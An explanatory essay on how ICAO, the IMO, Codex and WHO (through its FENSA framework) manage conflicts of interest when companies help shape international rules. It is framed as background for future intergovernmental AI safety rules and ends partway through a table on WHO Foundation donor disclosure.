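# Conflict-of-interest rules for private-sector engagement in intergovernmental bodies, and their use for AI safety rules

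## How private firms can influence an intergovernmental rule-setter

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or treaty conference whose members are states, which make its decisions. Some of these bodies write rules for whole industries, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for aviation, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for shipping, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's food agency, for food. Companies have no vote in these three bodies, but they take part in most stages of the work because officials need their knowledge and they stand to gain or lose from the result. Such bodies use conflict-of-interest rules to try to draw on companies' knowledge without letting them make the decisions. Governments that wanted to agree safety rules for advanced AI would face the same problem, because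 the companies that build the most capable systems also know the most about them.

Rules that look like technicalities can involve large sums of money. In 2016 the IMO's environment committee set 2020 as the start date for a worldwide cap on sulphur pollution from ships. *Inside the Blue Box*, Hendriksen's (2020) doctoral study of the IMO, cites an estimate that the cap would add $60 billion a year to the industry's fuel costs. Codex standards are officially voluntary, but Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* that poorer countries often copy them word for word into national law. A country whose own rules go further may also face a challenge under international trade law.

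### From proposal to adoption

ICAO says its standards typically take about two years from first proposal to adoption, and Codex texts can take several. Although the details differ, much the same groups handle a draft in each body. The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (FENSA, 2016), which governs WHO's dealings with companies, nongovernmental organisations, foundations and universities, divides norm-setting into four stages: gathering information, preparing the text, elaborating it and deciding on it. This breadth matters because a firm that shapes the evidence influences the rule even if it takes no part in the vote.

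Someone first has to propose the rule. At the IMO, this is in principle up to states. In Codex, a government or a Codex committee usually does it, with a discussion paper on what the text should achieve, according to Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex texts*. ICAO is more open. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* lists industry as a source of new work, along with accident investigators, regional bodies and states. A firm can influence this stage by supplying data showing that a problem is serious, or that it is too small to need a rule. Where only states may propose rules, it can also look for a government to act as sponsor. IMO delegates spent several sessions debating whether soot from ships called for tighter rules at all, and such debates favour whoever has the measurements.

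Once member states have agreed to take up the work and set its scope, the body's permanent staff, called the secretariat, prepare the papers. The Codex secretariat arranges the first draft. The IMO's staff of about 300 are not allowed to initiate rules, but they handle the documents, help the chairs prepare, and run the projector while delegates amend the text on screen. A company can fund a secretariat's programme or second an employee to it, which means lending the employee while still paying their salary. Either arrangement can influence the work indirectly, because staff may spend more time on funded topics, ask the seconded colleague for figures, or hesitate to annoy a donor. WHO accepts no secondments from companies.

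Expert committees do much of the drafting. ICAO's technical panels typically bring together specialists from states and international organisations, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation. Uniting Aviation describes ICAO's review bodies as generally a mix of state and industry experts. A seat on such a committee may give a firm more influence than a speech at the final meeting. The pilots' federation IFALPA, an observer at ICAO, wrote in its magazine InterPilot (2016) that its best opportunity to influence a standard was in the panel discussions, before a draft goes out to governments. The same reasoning would apply to an aircraft manufacturer.

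Then the draft goes out for comment. ICAO sends it to states and industry, Codex circulates it to members and observers for two rounds, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives its member states 120 days to respond. In Germany, according to GRS's *Development of IAEA safety standards*, interested parties can send proposed amendments to the responsible ministry, which compiles and forwards them to the agency. A company's wording can therefore reach the IAEA as part of a government's submission.

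When states negotiate the text, companies can take part in two ways. One is observer status, which lets an organisation attend and usually speak, but not vote. About 80 non-state organisations have this status at the IMO, most of them industry associations, and they may submit papers and join the working groups that do the detailed drafting. In the Codex committee on food labelling, Boatwright and colleagues counted 34 industry organisations among the observers between 2016 and 2023, against 12 from civil society. Codex classes both as "non-governmental organisations", so a delegate cannot tell from the label alone whether an observer represents industry or civil society.

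Firms can also take part through national delegations, because governments choose their own delegates and may include company staff. At an International Maritime Organization environment meeting in April 2018, Hendriksen found that seven of Brazil's 22 delegates came from the oil company Petrobras and the mining company Vale. Industry filled 13 of Denmark's 24 places and none of Panama's six. The campaign group Transparency International found that eight of the Marshall Islands' twelve representatives at a 2017 meeting worked for the private company that runs the country's ship registry, and that no conflict-of-interest rules applied to such appointees, according to the trade news site Bunker Index (2018). Company staff on a delegation can speak for the state. Hendriksen watched an industry representative do so and noted that the other delegates seemed to find it completely normal.

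States take the final decision, through the 36 members of ICAO's Council, the Codex Commission, or the relevant IMO committee. Formal votes can be rare. When Hendriksen wrote, the IMO's environment committee had last recorded one in 2011. Delegates usually proceed by consensus, and the chair, who is a state's delegate, sums up the discussion and determines what the consensus is. In *Breaking Through*, Prehn (2025) concludes that the chair is the most influential person in the process on contentious issues, and that the outcome sometimes matches no delegation's preferences. Prehn formerly worked for the trade association Danish Maritime. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry simply controls the agency.

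### What counts as a conflict of interest

Under paragraph 22 of FENSA, a conflict of interest arises where a stake in the outcome of WHO's work could unduly influence the independence or objectivity of professional judgement or actions regarding that work, or could reasonably be perceived to do so. FENSA calls the stake a secondary interest and WHO's work the primary interest. The stake need not be financial. For example, a scientist who has spent a career defending one method has a stake in a guideline that might drop it.

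The World Health Assembly added that a conflict of interest does not in itself mean that anyone has acted improperly, only that there is a risk of it. Suppose an engineer from an engine manufacturer sits on a panel that drafts emission limits. Her advice may be honest, but she still has a conflict, because nobody on the panel can check what she would have advised if she worked for someone else, and she may not know herself. Treating the conflict as a risk lets the body act before any harm occurs and without accusing her of anything. It also means that the number of industry delegates, however lopsided, cannot show that industry got the rules it wanted.

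The Codex guideline on front-of-pack nutrition labels is a good test of industry influence. In the years that Boatwright and colleagues studied, 16.1% of national delegates came from industry and 0.9% from civil society. The guideline's first electronic working group had 14 food-industry organisations and four for consumers and public health. Yet Shats, Berasi and colleagues (2025), in *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling*, judge that the final text held industry influence "at bay". The text recognises mandatory labels as legitimate and calls for the label's format to be supported by consumer research. Delegates also replaced "collaboration" with "consultation" in the passage on how governments should work with industry and others, to leave governments room for their own safeguards. The research team included staff of UNICEF, which had argued for the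 public-health side, so the judgement is partly a participant's, although the wording changes are on record.

FENSA separates individual from institutional conflicts of interest. An individual conflict belongs to a person, such as an expert or staff member who owns shares in an affected company. An institutional conflict arises from the organisation's own dealings with an outside body. For example, an agency that relies on a manufacturer's donations while preparing a standard for that manufacturer's products has a reason to be lenient, even if none of its staff have private ties to the company. Disclosure of experts' shareholdings will not reveal this conflict. Under paragraph 26, the risk of institutional conflict could be highest where a non-state actor's economic interests conflict with WHO's policies, and in particular with its independence in setting norms. The distinction is also used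 outside WHO, and the UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of Mechanisms and Policies Addressing Conflict of Interest* (2017) collects definitions of both kinds.

A company employee on a government's delegation fits neither category comfortably. The government appointed the employee, who is not the organisation's expert or staff member, and the organisation has made no agreement with the employer.

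IBFAN (2024), a campaign network on baby food, calls WHO's definition "confusing and incorrect" and complains that WHO is strong on interference by the tobacco industry but often silent on other industries that harm health. The wording of paragraph 24 is somewhat confusing, because it describes an institutional conflict in terms of an outsider's "conflicting interest". A soft-drinks company and a health agency want different things, but the agency has a conflict of interest only when its own judgement is at risk, for instance because it has come to depend on the company's money.

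### Four responses

A body that has found a conflict can respond in four basic ways:

- Disclose: the participant reveals the tie and carries on. Non-state organisations at WHO's governing meetings must declare their delegates' affiliations.
- Manage: the participant stays, under conditions. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries lets industry representatives advise the country's Codex delegation, with a duty to act in good faith and promote New Zealand's interests.
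- Recuse: the participant withdraws from one discussion or decision. An expert with shares in a vaccine maker leaves the room while the committee assesses that vaccine.
- Exclude: the body refuses to deal with the participant at all. WHO does not engage with the tobacco industry or the arms industry.

Disclosure lets the body keep a firm's expertise but doesn't reduce the firm's influence, and it helps only if somebody reads the declaration and is prepared to act on it. Exclusion removes the firm's influence in meetings, but the body also loses the firm's knowledge. Management ranges from strict limits on a participant's role to a promise of good behaviour. New Zealand's condition is a milder form of management, and it may constrain very little where a government equates its exporters' interests with the national interest.

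Inviting the opposing side as well, a popular remedy, does not resolve a conflict of interest, because it adds a second partisan rather than a disinterested judge. Legal experts at a WHO consultation in October 2015, quoted by the health network G2H2, accepted that a diverse committee may represent more interests. They denied that diversity deals with conflicts of interest, because one participant's conflict "does not balance out" another's.

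### Why rule-setters keep firms in the room

There is a serious case for letting firms help write the rules. Nitrogen oxides, for example, are pollutants that form during combustion, so how much a ship emits depends on the engine's design and how hard it is running. A limit on these emissions is therefore in practice a rule about engine design. The people who know what engines can do are largely those who build them, and they will have to build the ones that comply. A committee that drafted the limit without them could easily set one that is unworkable or weaker than the technology allows.

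The same people have a financial stake in the answer, and their interests often conflict. To meet the sulphur cap, a shipowner can buy cleaner fuel or fit an exhaust-cleaning device called a scrubber, which costs $2.5–3 million on a large new ship and up to $4.5 million as a retrofit. That expense is revenue for the scrubber's manufacturer, so different industries frequently argue with one another in these negotiations. This helps the rule-setter somewhat, because rivals have good reason to expose each other's bad figures, but none of them is there to represent the public's interests.

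Hendriksen spent almost 300 hours observing sessions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) to find out how firms influence its decisions. In this account, a firm's argument must meet three conditions to succeed. State delegates must recognise it as the right kind of argument, which at the IMO generally means a technical one. They must find the reasoning sound. And the chair and delegates must regard the issue as not too political for industry to settle. On greenhouse gases, where states arrived with fixed positions, firms could not influence decisions this way.

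Such influence is hard to judge from outside. In one exchange, a northern European state and a small industry association proposed a new certification procedure for a type of pollution equipment. A larger industry association replied that the proposal rested on "misleading assumptions" and could weaken environmental protection. A large Asian state then sided with the larger association, saying that the European approach was not rational. An observer could describe this as experts stopping a bad rule, or as one trade group blocking a proposal that suited another. Only someone able to check the technical claim could tell which description is right.

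For that reason Hendriksen, whose research the Danish Maritime Fund paid for, puts much weight on the competence of state delegates. Shared norms about honest technical argument restrained firms at the IMO even where formal rules were weak, but the norms worked because many governments had sent delegates who could evaluate industry's claims. Not every government can send such delegates. Of the 61 countries at an average meeting of the Codex labelling committee, three were low-income.

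## Screening outside organisations: WHO's Framework of Engagement

Governments that cannot send delegates able to check a company's technical claims need some other protection. As part of that protection at WHO, staff look into an outside organisation before any meeting and decide whether to deal with it, and on what terms. They do this under the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors (FENSA), which applies to much more than meetings. Staff should screen every engagement, including donations of medicines, joint awareness campaigns and talks by staff members at industry conferences.

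Before 2016, WHO dealt with nongovernmental organisations under principles from 1987 and with companies under separate guidelines from 2001. It held informal consultations on a new policy in October 2013. According to the chair's report, published by WHO (2016), member states met in July 2015 to settle the text, failed to finish and reconvened in December. The World Health Assembly adopted the framework on 28 May 2016, replacing both earlier sets of rules. IP-Watch (2016) reported that many countries called the result historic, while the groups it would affect most had mixed reactions.

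### From proposal to decision

Screening starts in the WHO department that wants the outside help, called the technical unit. Under paragraph 27 of FENSA, the unit first considers whether the engagement would serve WHO's interest and fit the framework's principles, including a clear benefit to public health and protection from undue influence on norms. If so, it consults WHO's register of organisations and asks for any information it still needs. WHO's published staff manual lists the paperwork: the organisation's founding document, the members of its governing body, its donors and sponsors, any parent or subsidiary, and a signed statement about ties to the tobacco and arms industries. The unit adds a note on the project and its budget, then passes everything to a designated colleague, the FENSA focal point.

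Staff then carry out due diligence on the organisation and assess the risks of what it proposes to do with WHO. For due diligence, they compare the organisation's account of itself with press reports, company directories, analysts' reports and official records to find out who controls it, who funds it and what it expects in return for working with WHO. The risks depend on the proposed activity. A drug maker might pose little risk when it donates tablets after an earthquake but a great deal when it comments on a treatment guideline. Besides conflicts of interest, staff must consider whether a company could use WHO to clean up its image or gain an advantage over competitors.

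Staff can then enter the engagement, continue an existing one, go ahead with measures to reduce the risk, decline, or end the engagement. Under paragraph 36, the benefits must outweigh the remaining risks plus the time and expense of the engagement. There is no scale for comparing these, so the decision depends heavily on who makes it.

The manager of the technical unit that proposed an engagement usually decides whether it goes ahead. WHO has a specialised screening office, the Due Diligence and Non-State Actors Unit, but it only makes a recommendation. The FENSA Proposal Review Committee, an internal panel for cases that staff refer to it, also only makes recommendations. The manager decides because the technical unit knows best what the outsider can offer, but that manager may have a project waiting for the outsider's data or money. Member states can check these decisions to some extent,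 because they can read a summary of each due diligence report online and ask for the full version.

Many engagements never go through the full procedure. Paragraph 28 lets staff use a simplified procedure where the risk is low, for instance because the engagement repeats one that WHO has already screened, or because it does not touch policies, norms or standards. All other engagements should go through the full procedure. The staff manual is slightly looser, since a focal point who thinks an engagement is high-risk "may refer" it to the specialised unit. *Engagement with non-State actors* (2018), the Director-General's third annual report on FENSA, states that WHO had also widened the scope of the simplified procedure by late 2018. It also mentions "thousands of engagements regularly entered into", which makes the change understandable. The wider scope also means that a focal point's first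 impression of the risk largely determines how closely WHO examines an engagement.

In a health emergency, the Director-General can relax the procedures further. Paragraph 73 allows "flexibility" when WHO has to bring in partners quickly, though FENSA's principles still apply. The Director-General must inform member states without undue delay and give reasons in the next annual report, so governments can object only afterwards.

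FENSA doesn't cover all of WHO's dealings with outside parties. WHO's purchases from companies come under its financial rules, while its assessments of individual medicines and pesticides have separate procedures, as does Codex. People who advise WHO as individuals fill in a declaration of interests instead. WHO would therefore screen a charity under FENSA, but would ask the charity's medical director for a declaration of interests if it invited the director as an individual adviser.

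### When a charity counts as a company

FENSA has a separate policy for each of its four groups: nongovernmental organisations, private sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. Staff must decide which group an organisation belongs to, and they cannot do so from its legal form alone. Under paragraph 10, the private sector includes businesses, their trade associations and any body, even a registered charity, that is not "at arm's length" from its commercial sponsors. To be at arm's length, an organisation must be independent of the sponsor, take no instructions from it, and clearly be neither influenced by it in its work nor reasonably perceived to be.

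Paragraph 13 requires staff to judge whether companies influence an organisation so much, "through financing, participation in decision making or otherwise", that it counts as a private sector entity. If its decision-making remains free of undue influence, WHO can still treat it as a nongovernmental organisation but apply some of the private-sector rules to it, such as refusing its money for normative work.

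These two paragraphs are not fully consistent. An organisation can fail the arm's length test on appearances alone, but the test in paragraph 13 is whether its decision-making is actually independent. Neither paragraph sets a percentage of income above which a charity is classified as a company. Two careful officials could therefore classify the same organisation differently.

### A hypothetical case: the patient group and the drug maker

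Suppose WHO is preparing a guideline on a chronic disease and opens a consultation. A patient group registered as a charity asks to take part. The group gets 70% of its income from the company that makes the most expensive drug for the disease, and one of its nine board members is a former executive of that company.

The unit in charge of the guideline asks for the group's papers and sees in the list of donors that the company provides 70% of its income. Because the guideline is normative work, the engagement doesn't qualify as low-risk, and the focal point refers it to the specialised unit. Staff there ask whether the company chooses board members, whether the group has ever criticised the drug's price, and whether it took the same position on the disease before it received the money. If the company approves the group's statements before publication, the group is a private sector entity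 whatever its articles of association say. If the board decides freely and has sometimes taken positions the company disliked, WHO could keep the group among the nongovernmental organisations and apply the stricter rules on money. A sceptical official could still object that a group with 70% of its income at stake cannot be "clearly" free of influence.

If the group were reclassified as a private sector entity, it could still comment on the guideline. FENSA's policies for companies and for nongovernmental organisations use almost the same wording on meetings. WHO can invite either to a consultation, should publish what they submit wherever possible, and gives neither any part in decisions. However, the group could no longer have WHO as cosponsor of its annual conference or lend WHO an employee, and it would face tighter limits on donations.

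So the risk assessment matters more here than the label. The company stands to gain if the guideline recommends its drug, and the group may argue for that. But the group's members also know what it is like to live with the side effects, which neither the company nor the guideline's doctors can report first-hand. WHO could reasonably accept a written comment, publish it alongside the source of the group's income, and keep the group out of the drafting. Refusing the comment would protect WHO slightly better, but it would lose the patients' evidence.

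### The register and the penalties

When WHO decides to engage with an organisation, it should publish a summary of the organisation's details in an online register, including its governing body, income, funding sources and main affiliations. The organisation must update its entry every year and is responsible for the accuracy of the information it supplies. There are four levels of information. The public sees only the first, member states see more, WHO staff have a working level, and a small number of staff can open the confidential files.

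For years, the register covered far fewer organisations than FENSA had provided for. By late 2018 it had profiles of all organisations with the privileged status of "official relations" with WHO. The 2019 evaluation found that it had no consolidated information on the others, so readers could not use it to look up which companies had commented on a draft policy.

Paragraph 69 lists what counts as non-compliance, including late or false information, use of the WHO connection for advertising, and attempts at undue influence. The penalties escalate from a reminder and a warning to a cease-and-desist letter, refusal to renew the engagement and finally termination. WHO must return any donation that turns out to have broken the rules, but it cannot fine anyone. An organisation that loses one engagement should not automatically lose its others unless the breach was serious and intentional. These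 penalties can hurt an organisation that values its access to WHO, but they are much less of a threat to a company that can make its case through a trade association or a friendly government.

### Official relations

WHO's 34-member Executive Board can grant official relations to nongovernmental organisations, philanthropic foundations and international business associations. Organisations with this status can attend meetings of WHO's governing bodies and speak if the chair agrees. Individual companies are not eligible, so a drug company can take part this way only through an international association.

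An applicant normally needs at least two years of systematic work with WHO, and attending each other's meetings does not count. It must also agree a three-year collaboration plan that is free of concerns that are mainly commercial. Applications are due by the end of July, and the Board decides the following January. If refused, an applicant must normally wait two years before the Board will consider a new application. The Board reviews a third of the organisations every year. In February 2026 it renewed the status of a wide range of them, including the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), according to IASP's *WHO Executive Board Strengthens Global Action on Mental Health and NCDs* (2026).

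Many organisations with this status are partly funded by companies. In August 2025 the newsletter Geneva Health Files published an analysis of public data by Dötzer, Bhadra G. and Patnaik (2025), *Examining Private Sector Support of Non-State Actors in Official Relations*. Of the organisations that disclosed the information, half received between 30% and 100% of their funding from the private sector. That range includes both a medical society that gets a third of its income from several firms and a trade association funded entirely by its members' fees, as expected under FENSA. The figure leaves out organisations that disclosed nothing, and it cannot show whether any sponsor influenced what an organisation told WHO.

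It is also not evidence that private backing has grown. *WHO Aims To Broaden Dialogue With Civil Society* (Fletcher, 2019) reports an earlier count by the health network Medicus Mundi International. Of 71 organisations seeking renewal, nearly two-thirds disclosed private-sector funding, and 24 got 30% or more of their income from it. Those 24 are a third of all the applicants but about half of those that reported private money, so the choice of denominator alone could account for the gap between the two counts. Both counts suggest that paragraph 13 is relevant to a large share of the organisations that speak at WHO's meetings, and Medicus Mundi asked WHO to apply that paragraph rigorously.

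### Tobacco, arms and the case of alcohol

Paragraph 44 of FENSA bars WHO from engaging with the tobacco industry or with non-state actors that work to further that industry's interests. The ban on engaging with the arms industry covers only the industry itself. If an organisation takes money from an arms manufacturer, staff assess each proposed engagement with it separately.

The wider wording on tobacco has been hard to apply. In its 2018 report, WHO admitted that it had struggled to define "furthering the interests" consistently. A law firm that defends a cigarette maker probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a packaging company does if cigarette makers are only a few of its hundreds of customers.

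Paragraph 45 is the only provision for other industries that damage health. It requires WHO to exercise "particular caution" when engaging with organisations whose policies or activities harm health and conflict with WHO's own policies, especially those on noncommunicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease. The paragraph names no industry, although makers of alcohol and sugary drinks are obvious candidates. Because it adds no step to the procedure and sets no higher standard for approval, it is hard to tell when WHO has broken it.

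WHO's dealings with the alcohol industry have been the most detailed test of the framework. The dispute over them began before FENSA. In 2005 some Board members, including the United States and Australia, wanted to include the industry in discussions, while Thailand and others called for a tougher approach, including a treaty like the one on tobacco. The then Director-General replied that alcohol was different from tobacco and that engagement was necessary. In 2018 the secretariat proposed dialogues with the industry every six months. Twelve countries objected, and the meetings became annual.

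Leung and Casswell (2022), in *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes*, compared WHO's work on a global alcohol plan with what FENSA requires. The alcohol industry and organisations linked to it sent 43 of the 189 submissions to an online consultation in 2019, and 63 of the 251 submissions to another in 2020. Leung and Casswell found no public record that staff had done due diligence or a risk assessment on any participant. In July 2021 the register had 218 profiles, none of them for an alcohol industry organisation. After an online meeting with the industry that year, WHO published the agenda but no list of participants and no minutes.

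WHO also had not asked the participants about ties to the tobacco industry. The brewer AB InBev was represented in both consultations, and Altria, which owns the cigarette maker Philip Morris USA, held 10% of AB InBev's shares. The second consultation drew 21 submissions from think tanks in the Atlas Network, which British American Tobacco had helped to fund a few years earlier. Leung and Casswell regard the involvement of AB InBev and of these think tanks as apparent violations of the tobacco ban.

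Leung and Casswell's findings on transparency are stronger than those on tobacco. Altria's stake means that a tobacco company profits from beer sales, which is not quite the same as a brewer promoting cigarettes. Money given to the Atlas Network does not prove that each member think tank received any. Whether WHO broke its own rule depends on the definition that it had failed to settle. On transparency, Leung and Casswell used only public documents and did not interview WHO's staff, so they may have missed some screening. But the missing records are harder to explain, because FENSA calls for a public summary whenever WHO decides to engage.

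Workload is probably part of the explanation. Nearly 230 of the 251 submissions in 2020 came from senders other than governments and intergovernmental organisations, and full due diligence on all of them would have been an enormous job for one consultation. For its next alcohol consultation, in July 2021, WHO did ask participants to disclose ties to the tobacco and arms industries, which Leung and Casswell welcomed as a major improvement.

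Leung and Casswell come close to saying that the bans should cover alcohol too. They point out that alcohol is a leading cause of death and disability, that its producers rely on heavy drinking for a significant proportion of sales, and that the industry shares owners and lobbying methods with tobacco. They want WHO to acknowledge that the industry's interests are irreconcilable with public health, and member states to review whether FENSA gives enough protection. At the Board in 2019, the anti-alcohol group IOGT International, backed by two large health alliances, warned against the influence of both the alcohol and food industries.

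Member states have shown little sign of agreeing to a ban. In 2020 several high-income countries opposed even a working group on whether an alcohol treaty was feasible, and the proposal failed. Campaigners would exclude both food and alcohol companies, but the case for excluding alcohol companies from norm-setting is considerably stronger. WHO's advice on salt and sugar depends on food manufacturers changing their recipes, so some contact with them is hard to avoid, and a ban on "the food industry" would have no clear boundary. The alcohol industry is easier to define, and WHO needs little from brewers to recommend taxes and advertising limits, which governments impose.

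### Too lenient or too slow?

Some critics say that FENSA is too favourable to business. They argue that by calling both businesses and public-interest groups non-state actors, WHO put them "on an equal footing" and made it legitimate for firms to take part in developing policy. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin reported this objection in 2020, and *Engagement with NSAs*, a commentary by the activist network People's Health Movement, quotes his account.

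The text of FENSA partly supports this objection. Staff must assess risks "without prejudice to the type of non-State actor", and the rules on who may join a consultation or supply evidence are nearly the same for a brewer as for a cancer charity. But companies face tighter restrictions on money, loaned staff and cosponsored events, so the objection is overstated there. One advantage of treating everyone alike is that staff cannot approve an organisation without scrutiny just because it calls itself a charity.

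The opposite complaint is that screening is slow and makes staff afraid of useful partners. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has expressed some sympathy with it. Fletcher reported that in January 2019 he told the Board that WHO should "manage the risks" and not be "risk averse", and that "FENSA is not a fence". His example was a fitness app developed with Google, which had worried colleagues who did not want to lend out WHO's name. He also promised to keep the firewall against tobacco. According to Leung and Casswell, the independent committee that oversees FENSA's implementation similarly wanted the framework to be an "enabler" of work with the private sector. Medicus Mundi told the Board that it was concerned by the slogan about the fence.

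The best evidence on this complaint is in WHO's *Initial evaluation of the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors* (2019), which the consultancy IOD PARC carried out. Its team read more than 120 documents and spoke to 150 people in interviews and focus groups, as well as to 56 contacts at countries' missions in Geneva. Its three surveys drew replies from only 17.5% of member states, 26.1% of the organisations in official relations and 18.1% of WHO's country representatives. The invitation that Baby Milk Action reproduced offered the organisations' survey in English, French and Spanish, three of WHO's six official languages. The interviews therefore deserve more weight than the survey percentages. The evaluators examined only how WHO had put FENSA into practice and did not judge its terms, which had been delicate to negotiate.

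Most of the people consulted thought FENSA had at least partly met its immediate aims. The evaluators were more critical of how WHO had introduced it. WHO approved an implementation plan only in December 2017, about 18 months after the Assembly's vote, and then made little use of it. PHM noted that WHO's oversight committee had also criticised the lack of a "structured, cohesive, project management plan". Of the 17 main tasks the evaluators tracked, staff had finished or nearly finished eight, were still working on six and had made no notable progress on three. The Proposal Review Committee seemed to have met rarely. Many staff did not understand who was accountable for the risks they were managing.

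The evaluators' findings on slowness were mostly people's perceptions. Some of those consulted felt that WHO's risk aversion might be blocking worthwhile engagements. Staff described an organisation "increasingly paralysed due to resolutions, rules, regulations and frameworks", although that complaint covered much more than FENSA. The evaluators could not calculate the cost of screening because nobody had tracked it. They also warned that staff might bypass the procedure if it became too burdensome, but had so far found no strong evidence of this.

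Both complaints could be right, because a small office that spends its time on routine cases will delay harmless projects and still have too little time to examine a major company's involvement in a sensitive policy. The evaluators recommended that the specialised unit concentrate on complex, high-risk engagements and leave ordinary ones to the focal points. WHO responded by reviving the focal points' network and the review committee and promising an engagement strategy. The People's Health Movement had wanted a separate strategy for civil society rather than a single one.

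The annual implementation report, EB158/42, went to the Board's session of 2–7 February 2026. The NCD Alliance, which represents groups working on noncommunicable diseases, welcomed WHO's progress in its *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (2026) but was concerned about "the growing number of engagement proposals involving private sector entities". It insisted that WHO's financial difficulties were no reason to relax the rules. In a joint statement published by IADR (2026), a dental research association, about 30 health organisations supported full implementation of FENSA and asked WHO to keep their statements as an integral part of its official proceedings.

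## Limits on industry money and loaned staff

When WHO is short of money, a company's gift is harder to refuse, and the manager who decides whether to accept it may be the one who would spend it. FENSA therefore sets fixed limits in addition to screening. Paragraphs 13 and 14 of its private-sector policy govern which companies WHO may take money from and how it may use the money. A separate paragraph bars companies from lending staff to WHO.

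### Which gifts WHO can accept

Paragraph 13 sets limits according to what the company stands to gain. WHO may take money from a company whose business is unrelated to WHO's, such as a bank, provided that neither the company nor a close associate does anything incompatible with WHO's work. It may neither seek nor accept money from a company if the company or an affiliate has a direct commercial interest in the project's outcome. In many cases, the project is in the company's field but the company has no direct stake in the result. WHO should then be cautious and invite other firms with a similar interest to contribute. If that proves impossible, it should explain why.

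A manufacturer of blood-sugar meters, for example, could not pay for a WHO study comparing meters. It might be able to help fund a campaign urging people to get tested for diabetes, as long as WHO also approached its competitors. Their involvement would reduce the advantage any one firm gets from the campaign, though all of them would still profit from more testing.

Paragraph 14 bars WHO from using any company's gift, in cash or in kind, for normative work. Because the World Health Assembly counted information gathering as part of norm-setting, the ban should cover reviewing the evidence as well as drafting the norms. No programme may depend on private money for its survival. The donor gets no privilege in return, no say in how WHO manages the work, and no right to mention the gift in its advertising.

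The ban on paying for normative work is the clearest of these rules, because staff can apply it without guessing at a donor's motives. The rule on dependence is vaguer, since it sets no maximum percentage. However, the ban restricts only how WHO uses the money, not which staff benefit from it. A company that cannot fund a guideline may be able to fund a training course run by the department writing it, and that department could then lose a donor if the company dislikes the guideline.

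WHO has smaller rules against buying influence over its meetings. A company may contribute to a meeting's general costs, but it may not pay for the reception or for particular people to attend, since paying for attendees would let it help choose the participants.

### Exceptions for trials and pooled funds

WHO decides case by case whether to accept a company's money for a clinical trial of the company's own product, in which the company has a direct commercial interest. The research must matter to public health and take place at WHO's request. WHO's involvement must be necessary either for the trial to happen or for it to meet accepted technical and ethical standards. WHO must also control how the trial is run and what it publishes.

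Paragraph 36 has a separate exception for new products that WHO and a company develop together. The company must first agree to make the final product widely available, including to the public sector of developing countries at a preferential price. WHO may then accept the company's money for a trial, on the reasoning that these commitments outweigh the conflict of interest.

The exceptions are reasonable, because often only the manufacturer will pay to test a product. But they weaken the separation between industry money and normative work. The results of a company-funded trial may later become evidence for a treatment guideline that the company could not have paid for directly. In that case, WHO protects the guideline by controlling the trial and its publication.

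The last exception covers pooled funds that the Health Assembly has set up, such as the one under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Manufacturers that use WHO's network of influenza laboratories pay into this fund, and no single firm can pick a project. Pooling removes most of the advantage one company could gain over another, but it leaves WHO partly reliant on the industry as a whole.

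### Staff on loan

Paragraph 47 of FENSA bars WHO, without exception, from accepting secondments from private sector entities. An employee on loan could see plans before the company's competitors did, and would still have an interest in their career at the company. WHO's staff manual requires the lending organisation to guarantee every secondee a right of return, which protects the employee but also means they always have a future with the lender.

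Nongovernmental organisations, foundations and universities may lend staff to WHO for up to two years, including extensions, and governments may lend them for up to five. The lender covers all the costs and, where possible, proposes at least three candidates, from whom WHO chooses. The secondee must declare their interests and may not manage or supervise others, approve norms and standards, or act as WHO's contact with their employer. WHO screens the arrangement and should publish it, with reasons, in its annual report. There seem to be few such secondees, with three in July 2018.

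The ban on approving norms is narrower than what governments had asked for. In 2016 the Assembly wanted the criteria to exclude "managerial and/or sensitive positions". WHO's secretariat kept the word "managerial" but replaced "sensitive" with posts that validate or approve norms and standards. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) asked in a subheading what had happened to the "sensitive" positions. Under the new wording, a secondee could collect evidence or write a first draft, since neither task involves approving anything. The staff manual does exclude any post that would create a conflict of interest, but this works only if someone recognises the conflict.

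A company's employee can also work at WHO without a secondment. Third World Network's *WHO Secretariat bypasses FENSA restrictions on private sector secondments* (2020) describes "nil-remuneration" contracts, under which a consultant works for WHO while someone else pays for the work. Under one such contract from 2019, the firm Preva Group provided an employee part-time, and the Gates Foundation paid the firm. WHO valued the work at $415,000.

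Third World Network, an advocacy group, calls this a secondment through the back door. That is partly fair, because the donor had chosen who would do the work and paragraph 47 does not mention consultants. But the consultant does not become a WHO staff member, and Preva was selling its services rather than subsidising WHO, so its motive was different from that of a drug company lending a scientist. The group is less convincing on how common the practice is. WHO had said that universities and foundations were behind the "vast majority" of these contracts, and the group inferred that companies were behind the rest, but charities could equally have been behind them.

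### The WHO Foundation

Companies can also support WHO through the WHO Foundation, a separate Swiss charity that has raised money for it since 2020. The Foundation screens donors using its own procedure, then sends WHO a grant letter specifying what the money is for. According to the WHO Foundation's *Gift Acceptance FAQs*, the donor to WHO is then the Foundation, which can pool several gifts. This can hide the original source from anyone who looks only at WHO's accounts. For example, WHO's list of 2025 contributions to its emergency fund names only "WHO Foundation" as the source of one $35,000 contribution.

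The Foundation's own disclosures therefore matter a lot. In *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, Maani, Adrion and Collin (2025) analysed the donor tables on the Foundation's website in June 2024. They grouped donors by industry and graded each period from A to E, using a scale that the website Open Democracy had designed for British think tanks. Open Democracy expects think tanks to name donors who give £5,000 or more, but the researchers raised the threshold to $100,000 for a global body, the same threshold the Foundation uses in its tables. A grade of B requires an organisation to name the donors of at least 85% of the money it gets in large gifts, while a D means it names only a minority.

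| Period | Donations disclosed | Share from anonymous gifts over $100,000 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to December 2021 | $28.2 million | 9.6% | B |
| 2022 | $38.4 million | 62.9% | D |
| 2023 | $16.1 million | 79.8% | D |

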